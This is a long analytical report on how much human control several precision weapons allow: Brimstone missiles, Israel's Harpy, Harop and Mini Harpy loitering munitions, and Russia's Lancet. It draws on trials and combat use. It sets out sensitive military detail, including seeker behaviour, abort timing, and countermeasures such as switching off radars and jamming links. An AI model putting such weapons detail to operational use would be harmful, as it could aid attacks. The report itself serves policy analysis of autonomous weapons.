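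A short flight also limits how much can change after launch. If the zone ends 8 kilometres from the aircraft, the missile reaches the far edge in about 18 seconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers about 350 metres in that time. The crew therefore has to know what is in the zone and what could drive into it from nearby, which is much easier than predicting what a munition might encounter over hours of searching.

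Making the zone smaller excludes more bystanders but may also exclude the target. Suppose tanks are moving at 10 metres per second and the crew centres a zone 2 kilometres wide on their last known position. The tanks can reach its edge in 100 seconds, so the crew must attack soon after receiving the report. If the zone is 1 kilometre wide, they have only 50 seconds. The zone gives the crew real control over the attack, but they need recent information to make it small.

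### How missiles in a salvo take different targets

Brimstone can attack several vehicles without anyone assigning a missile to each. The RAF counts a launcher with three missiles as one weapon, and Mulholland's briefing describes a jet carrying up to four such weapons, or 12 missiles. The attack mode determines how targets are divided among the missiles.

In a point attack, all the missiles search the same area, which suits a single important target. Nothing in the briefing suggests that the missiles avoid hitting the same vehicle. In a column attack with three or six missiles, each engages a different vehicle in the sequence, such as the first, second or third, depending on the number of weapons and the order of release. In an area attack with three to 12 missiles, each calculates its own search area from the target position, its launcher's number and its place in the release order.

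Counting along a column works only if the missiles all count the same vehicles. Suppose three missiles are instructed to hit the first, second and third vehicles they recognise. If a dip in the road hides the lead vehicle from the second missile, that missile will count the third vehicle as the second, and two missiles will attack the third vehicle. If the missiles' radar mistakes a bus between two tanks for a valid target, the missiles will count the bus too, and one of them will attack it.

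Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the British institute RUSI, gives another explanation in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*. He says the missiles communicate with each other to avoid attacking the same target. That is doubtful for the first version, which he was describing, because Mulholland lists a data link only as a future improvement. Separate search areas and counting rules would explain the same behaviour without communication.

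In a sea trial on 29 May 2013, one push of a button launched three missiles in less than a second at a formation of five boats, and each missile independently acquired and hit a different boat, according to Army Recognition's *MBDA's Brimstone simultaneously destroys multiple attack craft in salvo firing*. Four of the boats were moored and one was moving (AIN, *Brimstone Sea Spear Strikes Surface Targets In Salvo Test*, 2013), so this was a fairly easy test of whether the missiles could divide up the targets. A person had decided to attack the formation but had not specified which three boats to hit.

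### Why the RAF added a laser

Brimstone's makers offered a laser-guided version in 2000, but the Ministry of Defence did not take it up. It reconsidered because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. British aircrews there might have to hit a single pickup truck in ordinary traffic or a building surrounded by others, and they were rarely looking for massed tanks.

Defense Media Network explains that the rules of engagement had made the radar-guided missile unusable, because a bus full of schoolchildren and a pickup full of insurgents had much the same radar signature. Commanders wanted a person to watch the attack until impact. In 2007, the RAF issued an urgent requirement for a weapon with a "man in the loop". MBDA, the European company that now makes Brimstone, met it by adding a laser seeker to existing missiles. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the change would reduce the risk of targeting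 errors and harm to bystanders.

The RAF wanted the laser partly for human control and partly because it lacked a small guided weapon for buildings and other targets without armour, which an anti-tank radar was poorly suited to recognise. The laser gave a person control over the missile's exact aim point and widened the range of targets it could attack. One pilot who flew the first operational sortie in December 2008 welcomed being able to attack people, buildings and fast vehicles.

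Developing the original missile cost £370 million, and developing the laser version cost about £10 million more. The upgrade was cheap partly because it reused the airframe, motor and warhead, but the small difference still shows that putting a person back into the targeting process took only modest technical work.

### Three modes

A person using laser guidance points a beam at the target, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. The laser may be on the launching aircraft, on another aircraft or with a soldier on the ground. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023), the company's data sheet, lists three modes, which differ in who picks the object and when the last human decision comes:

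| Mode | Intended use | Who or what picks the object | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser only | Static targets that reflect little or no radar | The person aiming the laser | Shortly before impact, while moving the laser can still redirect the missile |
| Laser and radar | Fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings | The person aiming the laser | Probably when the missile changes from laser to radar guidance |
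| Radar only, fire-and-forget | Several targets at once | The missile, within the crew's search limits | Launch |

The second mode helps with speeding vehicles, because a person may struggle to keep the laser on one and the spot can slip onto the road or a nearby object. Supacat's *Brimstone on HMT600* (2024), a specification sheet for a truck-mounted version, explains that the missile can switch to radar once it has identified the object the laser is marking. The radar then follows the vehicle itself, providing terminal guidance onto a target that a person has chosen. It isn't public whether moving the laser after the switch would still redirect the missile.

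Even in laser-only mode, an operator who changes their mind may be too late to redirect the missile. If they need two seconds to notice a bystander and move the beam, they must start when the missile is still 900 metres away, and the missile also needs time to turn.

The radar-only mode covers quite different situations, and an observer who knew only that the switch was on "radar" could not tell which one applied. A pilot may see one tank, designate it through the aircraft's sights and launch a single missile at it. Or the crew may never see the target and launch at an area where someone else has reported vehicles. If the radar's range is close to Alabaster and Lewis's figure of 2 kilometres, the missile has to find a target after launch in both cases. In the first case it is looking for the tank the pilot chose, while in the second it may attack any vehicle that fits its target criteria.

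### What the trials measured

The RAF fired 22 missiles in its 2005 service trials, and 21 hit. According to Mulholland, the trials covered all the attack modes, single shots and salvos, and stationary and moving targets. Think Defence gives 30 hits from 31 missiles, which may include firings that Mulholland left out. Either result is impressive for a new missile, but 22 shots are a small sample, and 21 hits would be consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 77 to nearly 100 per cent.

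The hit rate measures how often the missile hit a target, not how often it would attack something it should leave alone. Think Defence lists tanks, self-propelled guns and armoured personnel carriers as targets in the October tests, and says that crews designated them by eye or with a targeting pod. Neither account mentions buses, cars or farm vehicles, and without them on the range the tests could not show whether the missile would attack them by mistake.

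To measure that risk, testers would have to put many civilian vehicles in the search zone and record how often the seeker misidentified one as a target. Even a low error rate could matter in traffic. If the radar misidentified 5 per cent of civilian vehicles (an invented figure) and 20 were in the zone, the chance of at least one error would be 64 per cent, assuming the errors were independent. The missile might still detect a tank first, but nobody could rely on that.

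Some later trials included neutral objects, but they don't settle whether the radar can tell a hostile boat from a harmless one. MBDA described the three boats hit in the 2013 salvo as inside a "kill box", with no damage to neutral vessels nearby. If the neutral vessels were outside the box, the test showed only that the search limits worked. Naval Today's *MBDA Demonstrates Dual Mode BRIMSTONE Missile* reports that a missile in a separate dual-mode test hit a fast boat very close to three neutral vessels, but a laser marked the target for that missile.

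In trials of Brimstone 2 in October 2013, all five missiles hit their targets, which were moving at up to 70 miles per hour, some of them through cluttered road settings, according to Defense Mirror's *MBDA Successfully Test Upgraded Brimstone Missile* (2013). CSIS reports that in these trials the missile acquired a fast target by laser before switching to radar. The result is good evidence that the radar can stay on the right vehicle in clutter once a person has picked it, but little evidence of whether the radar can pick the right vehicle itself.

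Ukrinform's *Britain sends Ukraine advanced laser-guided Brimstone 2 missiles*, citing The Telegraph, makes the stronger claim that the missiles' radar system can discount civilian vehicles. This seems to contradict the school bus problem, but both could be true for different targets. A radar set to find tanks may reject most cars and buses. Rejecting civilian vehicles is much harder if the targets include armed pickups, because civilians may drive the same model. Alabaster and Lewis raised a version of this problem in 2005, when they pointed out that no radar image shows whether a car contains a bomb or a family.

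### Modes used in combat

The RAF first fired Brimstone in combat in Afghanistan in June 2009. The British government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011) states that crews fired the missiles individually with laser guidance in Afghanistan, and in Libya until mid-September 2011. It doesn't distinguish missiles guided only by laser from those that switched to radar before impact, but a person had marked the target in both cases.

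The exception came on 15 September 2011, near the Libyan town of Sebha. NATO had located a large concentration of government armoured vehicles, and two Tornados fired a salvo of radar-guided missiles at them. This was the first time the technique had been used in combat. Lake, in *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success*, counts 24 missiles: six from the first aircraft, 12 from the second and then six more from the first. Think Defence gives the number as 22.

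The government reported seven or eight vehicles on fire, about one for every three missiles, and thought the salvo had probably destroyed or damaged more. A small warhead can wreck a tank without setting it alight, and two missiles may have hit the same vehicle. CSIS notes that there were no reports of harm to bystanders. The Sebha strike shows that a radar salvo can work against massed armour, but we can't judge how accurate it was without a full public assessment.

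Brimstone's often-quoted success rate in Libya, 98 per cent of more than 120 missiles, is mainly evidence for laser guidance, so it doesn't fill this gap. Most of the missiles outside the Sebha salvo had a person's laser to follow. The rate allows only two or three failures in the whole campaign, so either nearly every missile fired at Sebha hit something or the figure leaves out that salvo.

British aircraft used 230 Brimstones in Iraq and Syria between November 2014 and September 2016. The published total isn't broken down by mode. Crews probably marked most targets with a laser, because they were often attacking single vehicles or small groups, and Think Defence identifies the missiles used against Islamic State as the dual-mode version. There is no public report of a radar-only salvo in Syria.

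The best clue to how Ukraine's Brimstones were guided is which version it received. According to The Armourer's Bench, film of launches from a truck appeared in May 2022, but signs of the dual-mode Brimstone 2 appeared only in footage from that November. Experts cited by RUSI believe Britain supplied the first version. If so, those missiles had no laser seeker and must have used radar. TWZ's *Truck-Mounted Brimstone Missile Launcher Emerges In Ukraine* describes a missile that finds targets by itself once it reaches a designated area. But launch footage cannot show whether the crew had a particular tank in mind or only an area. Brimstone 2 can use either seeker, and which mode crews used is also unknown.

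### The Brimstone 3B upgrade

The newest version, Brimstone 3, combines new 3A hardware with a 3B software upgrade. Hughes, in *UK MoD awards MBDA contract for Brimstone 3B advanced software upgrade*, reports that the Ministry of Defence ordered the software in April 2020 for £197 million. He doesn't say how it affects targeting. The 3A hardware has more memory and processing power and was meant to support later software, according to Shephard Media's *MBDA receives Brimstone CSP contract*.

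Software could add new types of target to the library, improve how the missile tells them apart, or improve navigation while leaving target selection much as it was. Nothing public indicates that 3B takes a decision away from the crew. By October 2026, the ministry had cleared Brimstone 3 for operational use on Protector, a remotely piloted aircraft whose pilot is still involved in the decision to fire.

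### Has the crew chosen the target?

There are two ways to describe a radar-only attack. In the first, the crew has already chosen the target by picking a group of vehicles, drawing a zone around them and launching, and the missiles only divide the group among themselves. This description fits the American category of weapons that engage "specific target groups" and the UK government's 2024 statement to the United Nations that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons.

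Bronk, by contrast, calls Brimstone in this mode the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the Ukraine war, because soldiers give it an area and it finds and destroys tanks there. On this view, the crew chooses the area and the type of target, and the missile chooses the individual target.

As with the CBU-105 bomb, the dispute is over whether choosing a group of vehicles is enough, and the answer depends on what the crew knows. At Sebha, NATO had found the armoured vehicles before the Tornados fired, so the first description fits well. If a crew launched at a wood because tanks often hid there, the second would fit better, even if the missile and its settings were the same. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that outsiders generally cannot verify an operator's role in authorising a strike. For Brimstone, they would also need to know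 what the operator had seen.

Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, argues in *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* that meaningful human control requires control over an attack's area and duration and an understanding of the target profiles. Brimstone does well on the first two because its crew can limit the search to a few seconds over a chosen stretch of ground. The third depends on the missile's target library. A crew that does not know whether the library includes pickups, or how often the radar confuses pickups with other things, cannot judge which vehicles in the zone are in danger.

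## Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy: one family with and without an operator

Harpy can circle for up to nine hours before it attacks, while a Brimstone missile has only a few seconds to find a target. Harpy's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), doesn't advertise a human-controlled mode for it, although its relatives Harop and Mini Harpy can both work under an operator's control. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a current brochure, describes "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and mentions no operator.

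Harop has a camera in place of Harpy's sensor for radar signals, so a person can choose each target. Mini Harpy carries both sensors and is the only one of the three that IAI clearly sells with a choice of modes.

Most of the technical detail comes from IAI or from articles based on its material. Watts and Bode (2023) compiled public information on 24 loitering munitions in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*. They caution that they have not used these weapons or watched tests, and cannot tell which advertised features are in service. Most of the combat evidence comes from governments at war with each other.

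### How Harpy attacks a radar

Israel developed Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon. SIPRI reports that Israeli forces were very successful against air defences in that war by combining decoy drones with anti-radiation missiles. Harpy also attacks air-defence radars, and IAI advertises that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location.

The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), an article written with IAI's help, describes the flight:

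1. The crew programs Harpy on the ground, including the area in which it will circle.
2. A rocket booster launches it from a canister, usually on a truck. The wings unfold and a piston engine takes over, with a top speed of 225 knots.
3. Harpy flies to the area by itself and circles while its seeker searches for radar signals.
4. The computer compares each signal with a stored database of known air-defence systems.
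5. If a signal matches, Harpy dives on the source. It can dive vertically, because most air-defence systems cannot detect or hit anything directly above them.
6. If the radar stops transmitting, Harpy breaks off the attack. Watts and Bode add that it then goes back to circling.

If no suitable radar appears, what a Harpy does depends on its version and programming. Crews can give the newer Harpy NG ("next generation") a list of priorities, so that if it cannot find its preferred target, it attacks a secondary one or ditches in a chosen place. No version is designed to land, so a Harpy that finds no target is lost.

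When a Harpy has no radio link, its human operator is out of the loop. The radar's operators are best placed to stop the attack, because they can switch the radar off. Doing so protects them but also helps the attacker, since the radar can then no longer guide missiles at the aircraft that follow.

The automatic abort is hard to reconcile with one of Harpy's selling points. Air-defence crews often switch on a radar just long enough to locate an aircraft, and according to Breaking Defense's *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* (2026), Harpy is designed to catch radars in that brief window. But from its maximum altitude of 15,000 feet, Harpy needs about 40 seconds to reach the ground at top speed. If a radar transmits for only 20 seconds, Harpy has to be within about 2.3 kilometres when the signal starts to hit the radar before it goes silent. Harpy could store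 the radar's position and dive on that point, but then silence would not end the attack, contrary to The Aviationist's description. More probably, it waits nearby for the radar to transmit again.

The short window also helps explain why Harpy doesn't wait for approval. An operator who took ten seconds to approve an attack would use up half of a 20-second transmission, and a radar-hunting weapon often works deep in enemy territory, where a radio link is easiest to jam.

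Some Harpys may nevertheless have had an operator. Watts and Bode record that IAI developed a datalink for choosing targets remotely, and SIPRI lists a human-in-the-loop mode for Harpy NG. The Aviationist, however, describes Harpy NG only as an improved autonomous weapon. A customer could have bought a version with a datalink, but it would differ from the one IAI now advertises.

### What a radar signal identifies and what it leaves out

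A radar must transmit to work, and a seeker can measure the signal's frequency, the length of each pulse, the interval between pulses and how often the beam sweeps past. These features don't change when the crew parks the radar under trees or covers it with netting. Identifying a target is harder for Brimstone's seeker, which must send out its own signal and interpret an echo that changes when a tank turns its turret.

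Harpy's anti-radiation seeker also loses less signal with distance than a seeker that relies on radar echoes. A signal that travels one way weakens with the square of the distance, but an echo weakens with the fourth power because the signal spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the signal to a quarter for Harpy's seeker and to a sixteenth for one that relies on echoes.

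Using several measurements together makes a mistake less likely. Suppose the database contains a military radar that transmits at 9.4 gigahertz, sends 4,000 pulses a second and rotates once a second (the figures are invented). A cargo ship's navigation radar may use the same frequency, but if it sends 1,000 pulses a second and takes two and a half seconds to rotate, the computer can reject it.

The match is less certain if the military radar can change its frequency and pulse pattern, as many modern ones can. The people who prepare the database can set wider limits so that Harpy doesn't miss such a radar, but Harpy is then more likely to match civilian radars too. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad in the same way, and a British Tornado fit them in 2003.

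Even a perfect match identifies only the type of radar. Both sides in a war may use the same type, as Armenia and Azerbaijan did with the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system. The signal also carries no information about people nearby, so a radar in an empty field and one beside a block of flats produce the same match. Harpy's warhead weighs at least 16 kilograms, according to Palladyne AI, an American company that has licensed the family. The seeker also cannot detect whether the radar's crew is trying to surrender, unless they switch the radar off.

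The crew can allow for this only by choosing the area and time. In nine hours, a truck-mounted radar can easily move from a hillside into a town, and if the town is inside the area, Harpy will attack it there. A crew can therefore choose a stretch of desert or open sea much more responsibly than a city, even though the seeker recognises radars equally well in both.

### Harop's camera, link and operator

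Harop looks much like Harpy and uses the same launchers, but a person stays involved in the attack. It flies to its area autonomously, while an operator in a control shelter periodically checks its position and status. When several Harops are in the air, the operator uses one to search for a target while the others circle. The operator picks a target in the video and starts the attack. Harop tracks the target and dives onto it, and another Harop can fly over afterwards to film the result.

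By this account, a human is in the loop. IAI's current brochure, *HAROP* (2025), is slightly less clear. It lists "man-in-the-loop attack" but also describes Harop as "supervised" by a human who can abort the attack if required, which could describe a human on the loop. The Aviationist's account is clearer because it specifies that the operator initiates the dive.

All of this depends on the datalink, which carries video to the operator and commands back. The Aviationist gives its range as about 200 kilometres. An older report, FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*, describes a satellite link that let the operator select targets throughout the flight. The brochure's claim of resistance to jamming concerns satellite navigation, so it doesn't establish that the video and commands would get through. It is also unclear what Harop does if it loses the link after the operator has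 started a dive. If it continues, the operator can no longer abort the attack they approved.

SIPRI reports that operators of such weapons can abort an attack until a few seconds before impact. A rough calculation for Harop gives a similar limit. Harop dives at about 112 metres per second. If it can pull out of a vertical dive at 3 g, it needs about 430 metres of height to do so, and it falls another 220 metres if the operator takes two seconds to react. The operator must therefore notice a bystander when Harop is still about 650 metres up, nearly six seconds before impact. Detonating the munition in the air would take less height, but its fragments would still fall to the ground.

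Several secondary sources say that Harop also has a fully autonomous mode. SIPRI's 2017 survey describes one that seems to be only for attacks on air defences. Airforce Technology lists two guidance modes and an anti-radar homing system. DIMSE, a database of Israeli military exports, also lists both modes, but it says that an unused Harop can fly home and land, whereas The Aviationist explains that IAI fitted landing gear only to test prototypes.

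These claims might describe an early version or a special order, or they might come from confusing Harop with Harpy, since people have sometimes called Harop "Harpy 2". General definitions of loitering munitions add to the confusion. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* reports that Scharre defined them as weapons that choose and attack targets with no way for a human to intervene. That describes Harpy well but not the Harop that IAI now sells.

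The current Harop very probably needs an operator to start an attack. IAI has a commercial reason to emphasise human control, because many buyers worry about harming civilians. But it openly advertises full autonomy for Harpy, in a brochure dated the same month as Harop's, so it would have little reason to hide the same feature in Harop. The software's ability to act alone is harder to judge. According to its brochure, Harop locates and identifies targets and plans its attack route. The software might therefore need only the operator's command to attack, or it might identify targets too poorly to be trusted without an operator.

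New software may change the roles of the three munitions. In June 2026, Palladyne AI announced an exclusive licence to build all three in the United States. Its chief executive, Ben Wolff, told Breaking Defense that its SwarmOS software could run on the existing hardware and let the munitions share sensor data with each other, other vehicles and control consoles. A Harpy could then send a radar's position to a Harop, whose operator could look at the site before attacking, which would add human judgement to a radar hunt. Wolff did not describe removing Harop's operator, although Palladyne's product page lists "autonomous collaborative strike" among Harop's roles.

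### Mini Harpy's two modes

IAI unveiled Mini Harpy in 2019. It weighs about 50 kilograms, carries a warhead of 7 or 8 kilograms and can circle for one to two hours. It has both seekers, so it can attack a transmitting radar or a vehicle that emits nothing.

| | Harpy | Harop | Mini Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Anti-radiation seeker | Daylight and infrared camera | Both |
| Link to an operator | None advertised, though IAI has developed one | Two-way datalink | Two-way datalink |
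| Who or what selects the target | The munition, using its signal database | The operator, using video | The operator or the munition, depending on the mode |
| Abort | Automatic, if the radar goes silent | By the operator | By the operator, reportedly in either mode |

According to The Aviationist, Mini Harpy can select a target fully autonomously when it uses its anti-radiation seeker, but the operator selects the target when it uses its camera. In either mode, the operator can abort the attack at any stage and send the munition back to circle for another attempt. IAI (2019) likewise promised control "up to the last moment". If these accounts are right, the autonomous mode has a human on the loop as long as the link works, which is more control than a Harpy crew has.

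The two seekers can also work together. Watts and Bode report that when the anti-radiation seeker detects a radar, it can direct the camera towards it so the operator can inspect the site and approve the attack. The camera could show the block of flats that can't be detected from the radar signal. It might also help against a radar that transmits only briefly, because the vehicle remains visible after the signal stops. Using the camera this way requires time for the operator to look and a link good enough to carry video.

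IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) makes a broader claim than The Aviationist. It advertises automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types", which seems to include vehicles that emit no signal. The munition would have to recognise these vehicles in camera images, which is much less certain than matching a radar signal. The brochure also lists "man in the loop" as a way to avoid collateral damage, so IAI may mean that the munition finds and tracks such targets automatically while a person still approves the attack.

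IAI's product page for the Mini Harpy lists "Man in the loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option". In sales language, an option is often an extra chosen when ordering, so some armies may own Mini Harpys without an autonomous mode. The phrase could also mean that the crew sets the mode before launch, along with the search area, or that an operator can change it in flight. The Aviationist's account fits a change in flight best, since the operator takes control for the target search and the mode depends on which seeker is in use. But it doesn't explain who chooses the seeker or when, and public sources don't show which reading is correct.

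How much human control the weapon allows depends on who selects the mode and when. If the customer chooses at purchase, a government could rule out autonomous attacks by not ordering the feature, at least until a software update added it. If the crew chooses before launch, it has to predict conditions in the area for up to two hours. If the operator can switch modes in flight, they could approve each attack while the link is good and turn on the autonomous mode only when jamming starts. That is militarily useful, but the operator would stop approving attacks just as they were about to lose the ability to abort them.

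IAI's recent marketing has emphasised the operator's role. Army Recognition's *IAI’s Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears with dual EO/IR and anti-radar seeker* (2025), a report from a trade show in Washington, presents man-in-the-loop control as one of the weapon's main selling points.

### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2016 and 2020

Azerbaijan used Harop against Armenian forces in April 2016, possibly the weapon's first use in combat. SIPRI says the Azerbaijani forces reportedly used the human-in-the-loop mode. It lists six targets, including artillery, air defences, a runway and a bus full of volunteers. An Armenian spokesman said the attack on the bus killed seven people.

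The choice of targets supports the report about the mode. A bus emits no radar signal, so an anti-radiation seeker could not have found it. An operator almost certainly saw the bus in the video and decided to attack it. The operator may or may not have known that it was carrying volunteers to the front.

Harop played a larger part in the 2020 war, when it helped Azerbaijan overwhelm Armenian forces, according to Armada International's *Weapons That Watch and Wait* (2024). European Security & Defence's *Loitering Munitions Update* (2022) credits it with destroying S-300 launch vehicles and a Tor vehicle. No public source establishes which mode Harop used in these attacks. An operator probably used the camera to attack the S-300 launchers, because that system's main radars are on separate vehicles. The Tor vehicle carries both missiles and radar, so Harop could have homed in on its radar signal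 or an operator could have found it on video.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 8 May 2025, during four days of fighting, India attacked air-defence radars in Pakistan. The engagement mode is harder to work out here than in Nagorno-Karabakh because the two sides' accounts name different weapons. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau, in *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), credits loitering munitions with destroying radar and missile systems but doesn't name a model. Nautiyal's *India's Harpy Drones target enemy radar systems in Pakistan* (2025) reports that the Indian news agency ANI named Harpy. Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops, according to Dawn's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan*.

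India may well have used both Harpy and Harop. Layton (2025), in a study published by the Australian air force, reports that India attacked about 11 military sites with them, probably using target drones as decoys. Unnamed officials quoted in press clippings collected by DRDO (2025), India's defence research agency, said that Harops had struck air defences in Karachi and Lahore. Harop was likely involved, since both sides reported it, but the evidence for Harpy comes mainly from Indian media and analysts.

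The difference matters because a Harpy would have selected its own target, while a Harop would probably have had an operator. Photographs of wreckage may not show which one was used, since the newer Harpy has the same overall shape as the Harop. The seeker would be the clearest evidence, but it is among the parts least likely to survive an impact.

Pakistan's reported countermeasures don't settle the matter either. The Diplomat (2025) reports that Pakistan set up decoy radars to attract the Harops. Decoys that transmit would attract an anti-radiation seeker, but a convincing dummy could also fool an operator watching video. Quwa, a Pakistani defence site, cites a purported military source who said that Pakistan had switched off its radars and relied on electronic warfare. The source also said that some Harops carried receivers that recorded radar signals and sent them back to India. Switching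 off the radars would have defeated a Harpy, but not a Harop whose operator could still see the radar vehicle. If the source is right about the receivers, a Harop can detect radar signals without using them to choose targets.

Few of the munitions seem to have hit radars. The Diplomat reports that Pakistan counted 29 of the first 30 Harops as stopped, with partial damage to air-defence equipment and four soldiers injured. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* concludes from public data that the number of systems neutralised was almost negligible compared with the number of drones launched. India, however, claimed a "devastating" effect. In *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, Ladwig (2026) compares official statements with satellite images and photographs of debris, and warns that such evidence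 is incomplete and contested.

*Pakistan Claims Shootdowns Of 25 Indian Drones* (Overt Defense, 2025) reports that Pakistan's military also said a Harop had killed one civilian and injured another at Miano. An operator may have chosen the wrong object or noticed the people too late to abort. Or the munition may have come down there after Pakistani fire or jamming damaged it, in which case nobody had selected that spot as a target. India may have video and command records from its control shelters that would show which happened, but it has not published any.

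## Lancet and other drones whose autonomy is disputed

Videos of strikes by Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, circulate widely on social media, but how much it does by itself is still disputed. Some commentators have described it as possibly the first truly autonomous weapon on the battlefield, while people who fly it or study its strikes mostly say that an operator chooses the target.

Better evidence of drones choosing their own targets has appeared since 2025 for two other Russian models, the V2U and the Molniya. Ukrainian investigators recovered some of these drones with no radio link. Claims about a Turkish drone in Libya and a Ukrainian test in 2024 are much harder to check, since the first rests on a short passage in a UN report and the second on an interview with one man.

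### How a Lancet attack works

ZALA Aero, a company linked to the arms maker Kalashnikov, builds the Lancet. Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* describes a version that a crew of two launches from a catapult and controls from the ground. It has an electric motor, a camera in the nose and a warhead of 1 to 3 kilograms. ZALA advertises a range of about 40 kilometres and a top speed of 110 kilometres per hour.

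Another drone usually finds the Lancet's target. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 CSIS report, describes a scout drone sending video to a ground control station. The station selects a target, works out its coordinates and sends them to the Lancet with images of the target, either before launch or during the approach. "The station" presumably means the people in it, because CSIS calls the whole arrangement human-in-the-loop. By February 2023, Ukraine's military had observed that Lancets struck while Russian reconnaissance drones were in the air.

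The scout has to keep watching the target after launch. At top speed, a Lancet takes about 22 minutes to fly 40 kilometres, and a tank moving at 20 kilometres per hour could be 7 kilometres away by then. The operator needs the target's updated position. The operator then uses the Lancet's own camera to find the target and steer the drone towards it.

A Lancet operator told an interviewer that he can switch on a feature he called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job" as the drone closes in, even against fast armoured vehicles. By this account, a person chooses the vehicle and starts the attack, and the software steers the drone in its final dive.

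Those last seconds matter because jamming or a hill can cut the radio link as the drone descends. If the link fails 500 metres from the target, a Lancet at top speed has 16 seconds left to fly. A truck doing 10 metres per second covers 160 metres in that time, so a drone that simply kept its course would miss. With the software on, the drone can still hit the truck, but nobody can call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside it.

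### Holding, labelling and choosing

Reports about "AI drones" often fail to distinguish three abilities that need quite different software: tracking an object that a person has selected, classifying the objects the drone detects, and choosing one of them and attacking it without human involvement.

Holding is the simplest of the three. The operator of a standard Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, locks onto a target in the video. The computer then follows a moving patch of high contrast and corrects the flight path to keep it centred. According to CSIS, the software does not distinguish a tank from a van. If the link fails after the lock, the drone continues its attack.

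This modest ability is very useful to an army under heavy jamming. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier study based on dozens of interviews, reports that guidance of this kind raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10 to 20 per cent to 70 to 80 per cent, so that each hit took one or two drones instead of five to ten. Both sides had adopted it, with people still choosing which targets to attack.

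Labelling requires automatic target recognition software, which a maker trains on many images of tanks, trucks and other targets. The software typically draws a box around an object and gives it a name and a confidence score. It can run on the scout, at the ground station or on the munition, and in each case a person may treat the label as only a suggestion. The Ukrainian systems in the earlier CSIS study could recognise targets from about 1 kilometre away in combat and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions.

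A drone that chooses its own target also needs a rule that turns a label into an attack, such as "dive on the tank with the highest score, if that score is above 80 per cent". No person discards the software's mistakes, so it must classify everything in view correctly throughout the search. Suppose that a program examines ten video frames a second and wrongly finds a target in one frame in 10,000. In a ten-minute search it examines 6,000 frames, so the chance of at least one false match is about 45 per cent if the errors are independent. This error rate is invented, and a careful designer would require a match in several consecutive frames. A drone that only holds a lock for the last 16 seconds doesn't have this problem, though it can lose the target.

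### What the evidence about Lancet supports

CSIS found that ZALA describes better target recognition and resistance to jamming but does not name the software or say how much it does without an operator. Recent upgrades reportedly include sensors that work better in bad weather and software retrained on more images, so that Lancet can aim at a weak point on a vehicle instead of at the vehicle as a whole. But an operator could still have picked the vehicle in every such attack.

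The name "Ira" resembles IRRA, the software on civilian drones that ZALA sells. IRRA examines live video on board and marks such things as overheating equipment, forest fires and the edges of floods. CSIS infers that Lancet uses the same software, which the similar names make plausible. If it does, ZALA has working software that labels objects in flight. But IRRA sends its findings to a person, and ZALA's descriptions of the civilian product don't show what a Lancet does after it labels an object.

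It is difficult to tell from film whether a person or software is steering a Lancet. ZALA credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, which suggested that software had steered the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of one strike told CSIS that the Lancet's manoeuvres looked like those of a human pilot and would be hard to reconcile with an onboard program. The specialists know the weapon well, but they belong to one side in the war and were judging a single film. Their dispute with ZALA also concerns only the steering, and an operator could have selected the target even if software had flown the whole dive.

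The films are biased toward attacks in which the video link worked until nearly the last frame. A Lancet normally destroys its camera when it explodes, so footage from its nose must have reached the ground by radio. Commands travel the other way, so jamming might have blocked those alone. An attack without any link produces no such footage, though a scout overhead might film it from outside.

DroneXL's *The Promising Yet Flawed Journey of the Lancet Drone*, a summary of a Forbes article, draws on videos in which Lancets missed or hit something unintended. It treats these as failures of automatic target recognition and doubts that Lancet works well on its own. The doubt is reasonable, but a video of a miss doesn't identify the cause. If a lock slides from a vehicle to nearby debris, the software was probably tracking a pattern of light and dark that the debris happened to match. This tracking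 failure could also happen when an operator had placed the lock by hand. It would still be evidence against trusting the drone to choose targets, since software that can't stay on a vehicle is unlikely to be good at finding one.

Ukrainians who took apart a downed Lancet in 2023 found a Jetson TX2, a small module from the American company Nvidia that can run image-recognition software. Faragasso's summary says that the module enables the drone to seek and track objects autonomously, alone or in groups, but the body of the study calls Lancet's AI abilities "purported" and explains that such a module could help identify targets and pass the information to an operator. The more cautious description fits the evidence better. Another Russian company sought Nvidia modules for the Albatross M5, a reconnaissance drone, so having such a module does not show that a drone is a weapon, let alone an autonomous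 one.

The evidence that Lancet can hold a target is strong, because an operator has described using the feature. It can very probably label objects too. No public evidence shows a Lancet choosing its own target in combat. ZALA may have built a mode for this without using or announcing it, but commentators who treat it as fact are claiming much more than the wreckage and films support.

The same limits apply to any drone known mainly from footage and debris:

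| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A box that stays on a vehicle in the video | Software was tracking the vehicle | Who placed the box |
| A label such as "tank" on the screen | Recognition software was running on the drone or on the ground, unless someone edited the label in later | Whether the software could attack because of the label |
| The shape of the final dive | A hint about who or what was steering | Who or what chose the target |
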